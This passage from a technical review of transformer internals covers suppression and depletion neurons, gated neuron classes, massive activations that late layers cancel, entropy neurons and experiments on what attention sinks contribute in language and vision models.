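Gurnee and colleagues also describe suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years. They identify these neurons only by their output vectors, so a suppression neuron may not read the direction it writes against. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they fire when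 such a token is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many neurons that promote or suppress the token to get a better-calibrated estimate. If so, the suppression adjusts a guess that the model is still using.

### Opposition across whole blocks

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, studied the pairing of neurons' input and output vectors during training. They trained models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on educational web text, with three random seeds for each size. For each neuron, they took the dot product of the output vector with the direction in which a small change to the stream most increases the neuron's activation, averaged over a sample of text. This direction, unlike the raw input vector, includes the effects of the activation function and the normalisation. The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths, which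 the cosine ignores.

In the 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons wrote against the direction they read, compared with half at the start of training. Among the 16 neurons in each block whose read and write directions had the largest dot products in absolute value, 98.5% did so.

To check that training had produced this pairing, Oh and colleagues kept all the vectors in a block but shuffled which output vector belonged to which neuron. They measured how symmetric the block's response to small changes was, which increases when neurons write along the same lines as they read. Every trained model scored higher than all 999 shuffled versions, while untrained models fell within the shuffled range. When they shuffled the output vectors partway through training and then resumed training, each output vector changed to fit its new neuron.

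The negative sign appeared within the first few per cent of training. It formed in training on natural language, but not in training on the same tokens in scrambled order. So the architecture alone doesn't produce the sign, which depends on something in the order of the tokens.

These blocks do write in the opposite direction to much of what they read, but this is weaker than deletion for two reasons. A neuron with a dot product of −0.01 counts as opposed just as one with −1 does, yet it removes only 1% of the component. The opposition also comes more from the block as a whole than from single neurons. In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons paired with themselves, and the rest came from pairs in which each neuron read what the other wrote. Adding up one neuron's effect at a time would miss this.

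Oh and colleagues also examined what the neurons' outputs affected. Few of the outputs affected the next-token logits. Most acted through neurons in later blocks, which responded to the change. If the early neurons were only deleting content the model no longer used, one would expect later neurons to respond little.

Reversing the output vectors of the opposed neurons shifted the model's predictions towards common tokens, which shows that the sign of these vectors affects its predictions. But reversing −v to +v changes the residual stream by 2v, twice as much as removing the write would, so the experiment probably exaggerates what the neurons normally contribute.

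### Gated neurons, and a neuron that works both ways

Most recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the output of such a neuron as

Swish(w_gate · x̂) · (w_in · x̂) · w_out

Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to z for large positive inputs and dips slightly below zero for negative ones, to a minimum of about −0.28. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the output unchanged. This preserves the sign of the cosine between them but flips the signs of their cosines with w_gate, so only the first sign is meaningful on its own.

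In earlier work on 12 gated models, the same two researchers sorted neurons into classes by these cosines, with a cut-off of 0.5:

- An enrichment neuron writes in the direction that both its input vectors read. In a conditional enrichment neuron, w_out resembles w_in but w_gate reads something else.
- A depletion neuron writes against what both input vectors read, and a conditional depletion neuron writes against w_in only.
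- In a proportional change neuron, w_out lies along w_gate and w_in sets the amount.
- An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither input vector reads.

In a Llama model, a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7–11, belonged to a class other than orthogonal output. More than 80% of that quarter were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, enrichment dominated the early-middle layers, and the median cosine between w_in and w_out fell below zero in later layers. Depletion neurons were mostly in the last few layers.

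The cut-off is arbitrary, and many neurons labelled as orthogonal were not really orthogonal. In most layers, their cosines clustered on one side of zero. The label "enrichment" also covers more than repetition. For example, a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could have a high cosine if the two directions are similar.

Opposition is therefore common early in GPT-2 and late in gated models, while in the models of Oh and colleagues it is common nearly everywhere. Part of the disagreement may come from how gates affect the average. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron's gate input is 2 on 10% of tokens and −1 on the rest. Swish turns these into 1.76 and −0.27, so the average is

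0.1 × 1.76 + 0.9 × (−0.27) ≈ −0.07

The neuron strongly adds to what it reads on a tenth of the text and slightly opposes it on the rest. It is therefore classified as enrichment based on its weights, but as opposed based on an average over text. Oh and colleagues warn that the two methods can disagree on gated models for this reason. They also cite a follow-up by Gerstner and colleagues (2026), which sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones and compares them with mismatched pairs of vectors.

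Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, in the last of its 32 layers, shows how much the gate can change. Its output vector lies close to the unembedding of "again", and both its input vectors point roughly the opposite way. Going by the weights alone, one would call it a depletion neuron for "again". Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens and counted how often each combination of signs occurred:

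| Gate input | Linear input | Share of tokens | Effect on the "again" direction | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | next token is usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | raises it | "again" is often the right next token, as after "once" |
| positive | positive | 15% together with the row below | raises it | no obvious pattern |
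| negative | positive | 15% together with the row above | lowers it | no obvious pattern |

Because w_in points away from "again", a negative linear input means the stream already contains some of "again". In the most common case, the neuron reduces it, as the cosine predicts. But when the gate input is also negative, Swish reverses the sign and the neuron adds more "again". The neuron opposes what w_in reads when the gate input is positive and reinforces it when the gate input is negative, which on these figures happens on between 17% and 32% of tokens.

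The reinforcement is weak, because Swish never goes far below zero. The largest activation for this combination was 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 for the others, but it is still the only one with an obvious connection to "again". *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a small group of neurons that separate similar inputs by giving them very different negative values before a smooth activation function. Removing these neurons makes the model collapse, so it isn't safe to treat a smooth activation as zero for negative inputs.

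GLUScope's data for the whole model show a strong negative correlation between the cosine of w_in with w_out and how often the gate input is positive. So neurons with opposed weights tend to have their gates open, and on much of the text they do oppose what they read. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in models without gates.

Depletion in the last layer can't free room for other components, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding read the stream after neuron 31.9634 has written to it. The neuron's effect on "again" can therefore only change the prediction. The same applies, a little less strictly, to the other depletion neurons in the last few layers of gated models.

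### Large values that late layers cancel

The clearest cancellation in large models involves whole feed-forward blocks. At a few token positions, most often the first, a few coordinates of the stream take on values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, called massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these activations through Llama and Qwen models by comparing the stream after each block with the block's output.

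Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 4 writes the large values, and block 62 cancels them by writing values of the same size and opposite sign in the same coordinates, which returns the stream to its normal range. The blocks in between add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates. Other models follow the same pattern, although some spread the cancellation over several blocks. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

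Sun and colleagues also explain how a feed-forward block produces such values. For the affected tokens, the Swish function hardly changes its input. A gated neuron then multiplies two dot products, and in the neurons responsible both input vectors point in nearly the same direction s. The block's output in an affected coordinate is approximately

λ (s · x̂)²

where λ is a large constant. The square makes the output very sensitive to direction. In Llama 2 7B the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the normalised stream has length 64. If it is unrelated to s, the squared dot product is typically about 1. If it has a cosine of 0.9 with s, the squared dot product is 64² × 0.81, or about 3,300. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they all become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

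The first token reaches this direction regardless of which token it is. It can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In each of the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Some periods and line breaks also produce them later in a text, because early heads at these positions attend mostly to the token itself.

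### What the cancellation removes

Suppose the stream at one of these positions holds 2,000 and 1,000 in two coordinates, and everything else together has length 50. Its total length is about 2,237. After normalisation, everything else makes up only 2% of the vector's length. Now take a second token with the same two large values but with the rest of its stream at right angles to the first token's. The cosine between the two streams is

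5,000,000 / 5,002,500 ≈ 0.9995

Any block that reads the normalised streams therefore gets almost the same input from both tokens. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues measured cosines close to 1 between such tokens after block 4, although their streams had differed before that block. They say the model's normalisation largely erases what distinguishes the tokens.

But the rest of each stream is still there. When a late block subtracts 2,000 and 1,000, the cosine in the example falls from 0.9995 back to 0, and later components can again distinguish the tokens. The late block cancels almost everything at that position on the vector reading, but on the information reading it makes available content that the large values had hidden. The subtraction has to be quite accurate, because leaving just 1% of the large values (20 and 10) would give a cosine of about 0.17.

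A late block can do this only if the values are similar from text to text. After normalisation, a stream with values of 2,000 and 1,000 looks almost the same as one with 3,000 and 1,500, so the block would write nearly the same correction for both. The stream reliably returns to its normal range, which suggests that the block is removing a near-constant that carries little information about the text.

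This is also why Sun and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters". A parameter is a number that training fixes and that doesn't change with the input. The weights don't store the normalised vector at these positions directly, but the early blocks rebuild nearly the same vector on every run, so later layers can use it like a learned constant. Attention heads use it to form attention sinks, which are positions that draw a lot of attention whatever their meaning.

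### Whether models need massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
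|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output ("sandwich") | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich variant that normalises the input only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each entry separately | 153 | 10.0 |
| Feed-forward blocks with GELU and no gates | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 688 | 12.5 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |

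Sandwich normalisation limits how much a block can add at once. Apart from learned scaling, no entry in a normalised vector of 4,096 entries can exceed 64, so a block can't write a value of 2,000 in a single step. The largest activation fell by 86%, and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.8. The table gives only one result for each design, so the drop in perplexity may not be a real improvement. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a language model needs massive activations, or late blocks to cancel them.

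The version trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, supports the same conclusion. Its largest activation was more than three times the standard version's, and its perplexity was slightly worse. Once the large values dominate the normalised vector, making them larger changes that vector very little.

According to Sun and colleagues, Kaul and colleagues (2024) instead attribute massive activations to optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight separately. When Sun and colleagues varied the setting that controls how long past gradients affect the optimiser's updates, the largest activation ranged from 1,855 to 3,818. But changing only the normalisation brought it as low as 92, so an adaptive optimiser doesn't seem to be enough to cause massive activations.

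Earlier work compared massive activations to bias terms, the constants that many neural networks add to their outputs, and found that disturbing the weights behind them makes a trained model collapse. That fits the account of implicit parameters, and it is compatible with the finding that models trained without massive activations do just as well. A model trained with a constant adjusts its other weights to it, so removing the constant afterwards does damage, but a model that never had it can learn to predict in another way.

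In a third account, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) argue that massive activations cause the "compression valley", a dip in the middle layers where the states of a text seem to occupy few dimensions. A large value at one position can cause this dip without affecting the other positions. If 99 of 100 tokens have streams of length 50 and the other has the large values from the example above, the direction of the large values accounts for about 95% of the total squared length. A measure based on these totals would give the text little more than one dimension, even if the other 99 streams pointed in 99 different directions. Compression in this sense is therefore no evidence that those 99 tokens have lost any content.

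### Fading without deletion

The massive activations hide other content by making the stream longer, and the stream's ordinary growth with depth does the same to a lesser degree. If a vector b stays unchanged while the stream grows by 5% per layer, its share of the normalised stream falls to

1 / 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 0.14

after 40 layers.

Cancellation and growth can leave the next layer with the same amount of b. Suppose the stream consists of b, with length 10, and other content at right angles to it, also with length 10. One component might subtract 90% of b, or another might add a new vector of length 100 at right angles to both:

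| | Projection ratio of b | b in the stream scaled to length 1 | Other content in the scaled stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After subtracting 0.9b | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| After adding the new vector | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The normalised stream alone shows the same loss of b in both cases. The projection ratio distinguishes them, and so does the other content. Growth can't remove one item selectively, so the other content shrinks along with b in the second case but not in the first.

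Fading also has less effect on what the model can use than these shares suggest. If the stream is seven times longer at layer 40 in every text, training can give later components weights seven times larger for b, and they will respond to it as before. This doesn't work if the growth varies from token to token, since the weights are fixed.

At least one kind of neuron seems to work by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, because its output vector lies mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the norm of the stream increased greatly, and the final normalisation scaled down the rest of the stream's contents. The rank of the correct token hardly changed, but the model's probabilities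 became more even.

To see why, suppose the only two candidate tokens have logits of 3 and 1. The first token has a probability of 88%. If the neuron's output doubles the length of the stream without adding to either logit, the logits fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and the first token's probability falls to 73%. Everything that favoured that token is still in the stream, with a projection ratio of 1, but contributes half as much to the logits.

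Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron, since entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector points almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation made the stream shorter and the predictions more confident. The two neurons write in nearly opposite directions along a line that carries hardly any content about particular tokens, and they change the weight of all the other content. Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about the purpose because they set the activations by hand, and because raising the entropy neuron's activation made the model more confident in some cases.

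### Building exact deletion

It is possible to build a transformer that deletes a value exactly. Two ReLU neurons are enough for one coordinate. If the first reads c and the second reads −c, and they write their activations back with opposite signs, their combined output is

−ReLU(c) + ReLU(−c) = −c

which brings the coordinate to zero for any c, positive or negative. Normalisation would normally spoil this, but someone who sets the weights by hand can plan for it. If every coordinate holds either 1 or −1, the root mean square of the stream is exactly 1, so normalisation changes nothing and the cancellation is complete. If the block sets a quarter of the coordinates to zero, the root mean square becomes √0.75, or 0.87, and the next block's weights can allow for that too.

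Such deletion is most useful in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. With separate layers, a designer can give each result its own coordinates, as long as there are enough of them. A repeated layer uses the same weights on each pass, so it writes its results to the same coordinates. If the first pass writes 5 and the second writes 3, the coordinate holds 8 unless something resets it to zero in between. "Clearing a memory cell" accurately describes this reset, because the coordinate has a fixed role, the reset leaves nothing behind, and the next result would be wrong without it.

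Deep Delta Learning, the design by Zhang, Liu and colleagues whose update reads the raw stream, can delete a component without having to account for the scale, by setting its gate β to 1 and its target v to zero. One could run a trained model of this kind on ordinary text, record β and v, and count how often β is close to 1 while v is close to zero. This would measure how often the model deletes something when the architecture makes it easy.

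## Testing what an attention sink does

Massive activations produce near-constant vectors that give many heads a fixed place to attend, usually the first token. Researchers have described such an attention sink as a dump for attention that a head doesn't need, an off switch, a bias term and a store of shared information. These descriptions differ on what the head writes to the residual stream. An attention map shows only how much each position attends to the others, so it isn't enough to show which description is right.

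Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first full stop in a text, from every later position. The head writes 0.9 times the full stop's value vector, plus a little from other tokens. If that vector is zero, the head adds almost nothing. If it is (2, 0) in every text, the head adds the constant (1.8, 0), as a bias term would. If it is (2, 0) after an English sentence and (0, 2) after a French one, the head adds information about the text's language at every later position. All three cases produce the same bright column in the attention map. Maps from many texts can show whether the head sometimes attends elsewhere, which distinguishes a head that switches on for some texts from one that is always idle, but they don't show what the head writes.

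### What cache eviction showed

The idea that a head attends to a particular token when it has nothing to do is older than the term "attention sink". *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2019 study of BERT by Clark and colleagues, who saw many heads attend almost entirely to a separator token and guessed that this was a "no-op". Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, where they wanted a model to process endless text with a key-value cache of fixed size. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens, fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache.

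In one test, Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache. Its perplexity was 5,158 when the cache kept only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, the chat version of the model answered 0.25% correctly with only recent tokens and 80.89% when the cache also kept the first four.

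The damage varied a good deal between models. This is the perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, with the total size of the cache held constant for each model:

| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |

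Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to test whether their content mattered. Llama-2-13B's perplexity on the book was 5.60, close to the 5.40 it had with the original tokens. They concluded that the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. They attributed the sink to the softmax, which forces attention weights to sum to one even when no token is relevant. The excess attention goes to the first tokens because they are visible from every later position.

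Eviction is a poor test of what a sink contributes, though, because it also changes the weights on all the other tokens. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink with a value of zero, and the weighted average of the other tokens' values is u, the head writes 0.1u. Once the sink is gone, the other weights grow tenfold and the head writes u. The model could therefore break down even if the evicted token had contributed nothing. Setting the sink's value to zero while keeping the attention weights unchanged would avoid this problem.

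### A key without a value

Gu, Pang and colleagues looked separately at the sink's key and value in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's stream is far longer than those of other tokens from about the second layer on, but its keys and values are much shorter. The first token draws attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. They count a head as a sink head if positions give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. By this measure, 99% of LLaMA3-8B's heads are sink heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

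When the input was one token repeated throughout, the share of heads with a sink fell to zero. Without position embeddings added to the stream, identical tokens have identical streams, so they all look like the first token and the attention spreads out. In GPT2-XL, which does add learned position embeddings, 62% of heads still had a sink.

They then trained small models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, and gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so attention to it could add nothing to the residual stream. In every head that had a sink, the sink moved from the first token to the new key. The share of heads with a sink rose from 18% to 73%, while the validation loss hardly changed (3.73 before, 3.72 after). Adding a learned value without a key left the sink on the first token.

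Gu and colleagues next gave the extra key a fixed, nonzero value vector. When its length was 5, only 44% of heads still used the extra key as a sink. At a length of 20, only 1.5% did, and 26% went back to using the first token. The loss stayed at 3.71 or 3.72. Training seems to favour a sink whose value adds little to the output, and to produce another sink if the available one would add a large vector. Gu and colleagues therefore say that sinks act like key biases, which take up attention without contributing to the output.

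An extra key of zeros is less useful than a learned one. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra key and value of zeros, which is equivalent to adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. The model still depended on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them and 18.01 with four of them. This is probably because a key of zeros scores zero against every query. For it to receive 0.9 of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, each of those tokens would have to score about −9.1. If the key is learned, a query can raise the sink's score instead.

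The softmax explanation also predicts that sinks should disappear if the weights don't have to sum to one. In Gu and colleagues' small models, replacing the softmax with separate sigmoids reduced the share of heads with sinks from 18% to 0.4%, and forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one raised it to 30%. At a billion parameters, the sigmoid model had sinks in 2.5% of heads, compared with 45% for the softmax model, and its loss was slightly higher (3.10 versus 3.07).

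Some of the evidence that sinks act as a bias is weaker than it looks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements showing that sinks' contributions to each head's output point in nearly the same direction at all tokens. The survey takes this as strong evidence of a stable bias that doesn't depend on the input. But if a text has a single sink, every position receives the same value vector multiplied by a positive weight, so the directions must agree whatever the vector contains. Showing that the contribution is independent of the input requires comparing sinks in different texts.

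### Accounts of what sinks are for

Studies of how sinks form don't settle their purpose either. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that the first token attends only to itself, while later tokens receive averages, which vary less. When they prevented the tenth token in Llama-2-7B from attending to earlier ones, it became a sink too. Exaggerating how far its attention output differed from the average output also made it a sink, but only increasing the length of its output vector did not. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found a different mechanism, involving a learned query bias, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position embedding, and the key matrix. Models that lacked any one of these still formed sinks. If training produces sinks in several ways, they probably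 do something useful. There are at least four proposals for what that is.

Guo and colleagues (2024) describe heads that switch between an active state, in which they attend to tokens relevant to their task, and a dormant state, in which they attend to the sink and add almost nothing to the residual stream. If this is right, a head should not need a sink when its output can be turned off in some other way that depends on the input. A gate with a fixed setting shouldn't remove the need for a sink.

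*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) argues that sinks protect against over-mixing. Attention repeatedly averages information from different tokens, which can make their streams too similar. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a value of zero, it passes on at most a tenth of any change in another token's value to later positions. This explanation is compatible with the off switch, since it gives a reason for a head to write little much of the time.

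One result fits it less well. Sun and colleagues also varied which positions counted towards the training loss. When all positions from 1 to 4,096 counted, 46.0% of heads had sinks. When only positions from 1,024 on counted, 13.0% did, at the same perplexity. Over-mixing should be at least as much of a problem in long contexts, so one would expect sinks to remain common. Sun and colleagues propose instead that a sink lets a head ignore distant text and concentrate on nearby words, which is mostly useful when the model also has to predict from short contexts. (A model trained only on long contexts might also limit mixing by some other means.)

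Ruscio and colleagues (2025) give a geometric account, in which the sink is a fixed reference point for the arrangement of the other tokens. A constant vector added to every token can't provide such a reference point by itself, because it shifts all the residual streams equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. It could still matter after normalisation, or through the comparison between the sink's key and the other keys. To be more than a description, the account would have to predict something that goes wrong in models without sinks.

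Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute both attention sinks and the compression valley, the dip in the middle layers, to massive activations. But Sun and colleagues found that sinks and massive activations can each occur with little of the other. The variant that normalised the input only for queries and keys had almost no massive activations, yet 42.0% of its heads still had sinks. The model trained on positions from 1,024 on had few sinks, but it had an activation of 38,470, about ten times the standard model's largest.

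A head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys. Sun and colleagues held the total width of the attention block constant and found sinks in 11.0% of heads of width 8 and 46.0% of heads of width 128.

### How small the sink's value has to be

Fesser and colleagues give a procedure for testing what a sink does, which starts with the length of the sink's value vector. If a head attends almost entirely to one token and still writes almost nothing, that token's value vector must be short, and we can calculate how short.

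Let s be the sink, and suppose that each position i in some group gives it at least 1 − ε of its attention. Let V be the length of the longest value vector, with all values measured after the output matrix, and suppose the head's output at each of these positions has a length of at most δ. The output has two parts:

output at i = Aᵢₛ vₛ + (contribution of the other tokens)

The other tokens share at most ε of the attention, so their contribution is no longer than εV. The sink's part is the output minus that contribution, so its length is at most δ + εV. Since Aᵢₛ is at least 1 − ε,

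‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the sink's value vector has length at most 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. The bound also covers heads that write little because the sink's value cancels the other tokens' contribution. That contribution is so small that only a small vector can cancel it.

The bound quickly becomes useless for weaker sinks. When a sink takes only half the attention (ε = 0.5), the bound is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, which is longer than the longest value, so it doesn't restrict the sink's value even if the head writes nothing.

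### Two measurements and a swap

A sink with a short value vector is a no-update sink, which Fesser and colleagues call an "adaptive NOP" after the processor instruction that does nothing. If the value vector has ordinary length, every position that attends to the sink receives about the same vector. They call this shared-update sink a "broadcast".

The second measurement tests whether the update is shared. The vectors that the head writes at all positions form the rows of a matrix U, whose stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This is the total squared length of the updates divided by the largest part of it that lies along any single direction. If two positions receive (2, 0) and (1.8, 0), the stable rank is 1, and if they receive (2, 0) and (0, 2), it is 8/4 = 2. A shared-update sink should have a value vector of ordinary length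 and a stable rank close to 1.

Neither measurement shows whether the shared vector carries information about the input. To test this, Fesser and colleagues change the sink's value while keeping the attention weights fixed. They set the value to zero, or replace it with the sink's value from another input or the value of an ordinary token. As a further check, they leave the values unchanged and redirect attention from the sink to the other tokens.

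The first tests used two artificial tasks, with sequences of 32 random vectors. In the first task, an attention head has to leave some tokens unchanged and reduce the others to zero by writing the exact negative of what is there. Every sequence began with the same spare token. Tokens that should stay unchanged gave it 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. After the output matrix, the spare token's value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. A single head can therefore write to some tokens while adding almost nothing to others in the same sequence.

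In the second task, the model must find the token that best matches a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of that token to every token. The sink is now a different token in each sequence, and its value must carry that token's content. The table gives the squared error after each change. For the second task, the changes are made in the second of the model's two layers. In the last column, the right answer contains the other sequence's content.

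| Change | Error, no-update task | Error, shared-update task | Error against the other sequence's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Value of the sink in another sequence | 0.019 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Value of an ordinary token in another sequence | 0.500 | 2.013 | 2.123 |
| Attention redirected away from the sink | 0.144 | 2.269 | 2.332 |

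In the no-update task, deleting the sink's value has no effect, but replacing it with an ordinary value does a lot of damage, so the attention weights would have passed on a large vector if there had been one. Swapping the value between sequences could not have changed anything in this task, because the spare token is always the same. In the shared-update task, the swap makes the model produce the other sequence's answer, so the sink's value carries the content.

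The first layer in the second task shows why zeroing isn't enough. It also attended strongly to the right token, and setting the value there to zero raised the error to 4.37, more than in the second layer. But swapping in the value from another sequence transferred almost none of that sequence's content, since the error against it fell only from 1.914 to 1.868. The model's output depended on something from this sink, but not on the content that the task was about.

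### Sinks in pretrained vision models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token, usually with an extra token that summarises the image. Every token can attend to every other. In the DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models that Fesser and colleagues studied, the main sink is the summary token in early layers and patch tokens in deeper ones. Sinks occur in particular heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads have a sink on nearly 80% of images, while heads next to them never have one.

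In the giant version of DINOv2, the sinks formed two groups. One, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about 1. The same trained model therefore contains both kinds of sink, and the attention map would not have shown the difference between them.

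The interventions largely confirmed this division. For the no-update sinks, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink's value from another image hardly changed the patches' final streams. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value, or redirecting the attention, changed them much more. For the shared-update sinks, setting the value to zero changed the final streams substantially.

Replacing a shared-update sink's value with that of the same head's sink in another image, or with the head's average sink value, had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The vector that these heads share among all the patches is therefore largely the same for every image. In the vector reading, the head clearly adds something to the stream, and in the use reading, later layers depend on it, but the vector need not carry information about the image. "Bias term" describes most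 of what these sinks do better than "store of shared information". Replacement with the mean could also be used to test whether the erased output of L0H2 in GELU-4L is constant.

The swap changed the final streams less than an ordinary value did, but it may still have had some effect, and the small remainder could carry information about the image. One could test this by subtracting the average sink value from each image's sink value, then checking whether the difference predicts anything about the image and whether later layers respond to it.

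Fesser and colleagues also examined a DINOv2 model with register tokens, which have no image content of their own. The registers took over most of the attention that had gone to patches and the summary token. Most of the resulting sinks had small values, while a minority had ordinary values and a shared update. The registers had therefore moved the sinks without changing what kinds there were.

They also trained large vision transformers with and without four registers, using three random seeds for each. Average accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures was about the same, at 69.3% to 69.4%. Registers helped with labelling the regions of an image, raising the overlap with the correct regions from 0.438 to 0.499 on one benchmark and from 0.166 to 0.187 on another. This improvement could come from moving sinks off the patches or from storing something in the registers.

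### Giving heads a real off switch

If sinks exist because a head can't otherwise turn itself off, a head with an off switch should not need one. Gated attention, introduced by Qiu and colleagues (2025), supplies it. The model computes a gate from the normalised stream x̂ at the position that receives the update, and multiplies the head's output by it entry by entry:

gated output = σ(W x̂ + b) ⊙ (head output)

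The sigmoid σ gives numbers between 0 and 1. If they are close to 0, the head writes almost nothing at that position, no matter where it attends.

Sun and colleagues tried several gates in their 7-billion-parameter language models:

| Gate | Heads with sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Depends on the stream, separate for each channel | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Depends on the stream, separate for each head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
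| Depends on the stream, one for all heads | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Learned but fixed, separate for each head | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Depends only on position | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 31.1% | 10.0 |

These results are what we would expect if most of these sinks are switches. Gates nearly remove the sinks if they respond to the current stream and each head has its own, while fixed gates hardly affect them. If the sinks mainly supplied a constant bias, an off switch would not have replaced them. The two successful gates also reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to about 200. Perplexity stayed the same, so it is hard to argue that a language model needs sinks as a reference point, although a gated model might have found a different one.

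The result was different in vision models. Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with 24 layers and counted the sinks per image across the 368 heads after the first layer. They counted a head as having a sink if at least 90% of positions gave at least half of their attention to the same token. They classed the sink as no-update if the length of that token's value vector was at most 0.2 times the usual length, and as shared-update if it was at least 0.5 times.

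| Model | No-update sinks per image | Shared-update sinks per image | All sinks per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Gated | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Separate pathway for shared updates | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gated, with the separate pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Gating removed the no-update sinks, but shared-update sinks became about 40 times more common. Fesser and colleagues conclude that once gates can turn heads off directly, the model does more of its shared computation through sinks.

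The fall in no-update sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image depends heavily on how a sink is defined. If every position, rather than 90% of positions, must give the sink at least half its attention, the standard model has at most 0.02 no-update sinks per image, so there is almost nothing for the gate to remove. Shared-update sinks still increase under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56, and they increase from 0.00 to 1.05 if every position must give the sink at least 0.9 of its attention. However, each model comes from a single training run.

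The labels can also be wrong. When only half the attention is on the sink, the other tokens can still contribute a good deal, so a sink with a tiny value doesn't guarantee a tiny update. The opposite error is possible in the gated model, because the count uses the length of the sink's value before the gate is applied. A head could attend to a token with an ordinary value but add nothing because its gate is closed, and it would still be counted as a shared-update sink. Some such cases are likely, since a gated head no longer needs a small value to add nothing. Measuring the update after the gate, or setting the sink's value to zero in the gated model, would show how many of the 3.80 add something.

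The separate pathway in the table gives the model another way to share information by taking a weighted average of all tokens, passing it through a matrix and adding the result to each token with a gate of its own. The training objective also penalises the part of the attention update that is the same for all tokens. On the artificial copying task, the pathway alone made no difference, and the most-attended token still received 0.91 of the attention in the second layer. Adding the penalty reduced this to 0.06 and left the error about the same.

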